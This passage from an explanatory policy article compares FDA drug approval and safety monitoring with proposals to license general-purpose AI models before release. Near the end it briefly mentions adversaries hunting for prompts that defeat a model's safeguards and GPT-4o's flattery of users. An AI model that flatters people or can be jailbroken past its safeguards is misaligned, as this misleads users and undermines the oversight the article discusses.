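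The FDA may not always insist on these terms. A July 2026 review of 385 cancer drug approvals found that more approvals are now based on trials without a comparison group, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. The reviewers worried that the FDA was using accelerated approval too little. If the FDA grants regular approval on such evidence, the company does not have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval would have required.

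### The proposal to regulate AI models like medicines

*Safe before sale* argues for applying much of this system to foundation models, its term for general-purpose AI models. For the report, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and compared these models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concluded that the models are at least as complex and more novel, and that their risks may be just as severe.

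Its main argument is that the best place for an approval gate is after a risk has become visible but before it can spread. A product cannot pass such a gate until the regulator is satisfied with the evidence. For a general-purpose model, the institute thinks the best place is just before release, because thousands of products may inherit the same fault afterwards. The developer would have to convince a regulator that the model was safe enough, whereas under the EU Code of Practice it makes that judgement itself and reports it to the AI Office.

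Some risks become visible only in a particular product, so the institute wants a second approval stage for sensitive uses. It borrows this idea from the FDA, which requires additional approval for ready-made software in medical devices unless it has already approved the software for that context. A company that put an approved model into an energy network would still need the energy regulator's consent, but could get it more easily.

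The institute also wants strong monitoring. Downstream developers, doctors and teachers would have to disclose incidents, and regulators could inspect companies and demand new evidence. Companies building on a model would have to tell users which model they use. None of this would replace review before release. The institute points out that the FDA's incident reports capture fewer risks than its reviews before sale and its other monitoring requirements.

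The strongest objection to requiring approval before release is that nobody yet knows what evidence should be sufficient. Before a drug trial, the company and the FDA agree on an endpoint, the result the trial will measure, such as the number of heart attacks. Developers and regulators have no comparable measure for a model with so many possible uses. The institute acknowledges this and proposes starting with lighter approval requirements and more transparency, then tightening the requirements as the regulator learns. That seems workable, but the early requirements would stop few models.

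Approval may also be too expensive for all but large companies. Regulators could come to depend on the industry for expertise, since knowledge of the most advanced models is concentrated in a few companies. At the FDA, about a quarter of advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* adds that a regulator would have to define the boundaries of the AI market, obtain sufficient powers and survive legal challenges when it used them.

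The FDA approves some medical devices faster if the company shows that they resemble one already approved. Over several generations, devices approved this way have drifted from the use that the FDA originally approved. The Code's rule on similarly safe models could allow the same drift.

### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug's label states which disease it treats and at what dose. Doctors sometimes prescribe it for other conditions, but the tablet stays the same. An AI model has no equivalent of a dose, and its uses can change from one week to the next when a customer adds a tool or rewrites its instructions.

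Exposure is also harder to count for AI models than for medicines. Pharmacies know how many tablets they dispense, while a developer can count requests but doesn't know how many people each one affects. One agent may send 100 requests to pay a single bill, and one request may produce a letter that a hospital sends to 1,000 patients.

Sentinel can work because a patient's health record often contains both a prescription and a later harm, such as a heart attack. No AI record routinely combines a model's use with any harm that followed, so an AI version of Sentinel would first need the kind of linked data that Stein and colleagues proposed.

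Unlike drugs, models also have adversaries, who search for the one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. A low failure rate among ordinary users is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug.

Conspicuous faults, at least, appear faster in AI models than in medicines. A side effect may take years to develop, but millions of people can encounter a model's fault on its first day, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. The developer can also replace a model it hosts for everyone at once. Faults need to appear quickly because evidence that took 4.2 years to arrive would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months.

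### What carries over

Drug companies test their products on thousands of people under a regulator's supervision, and the FDA still finds new safety problems in about a third of those drugs after approval. Model developers should expect use to reveal faults that their tests missed. They should also expect most of these faults to go unreported if reporting is voluntary, especially since AI has no equivalent of a doctor whose job includes noticing harm.

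A developer that wants to release a model on less evidence could copy the terms of accelerated approval. It would name the missing evidence, set a date for producing it and agree in advance to restrict the model if the results were bad or late. The FDA's experience also suggests starting to gather that evidence early. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that full approval of cancer drugs took an average of three years when the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years when it began afterwards. For the bill-paying assistant, the developer and the start-up could begin recording disputed payments before they switched to a new model, so that they had a baseline from its first day.
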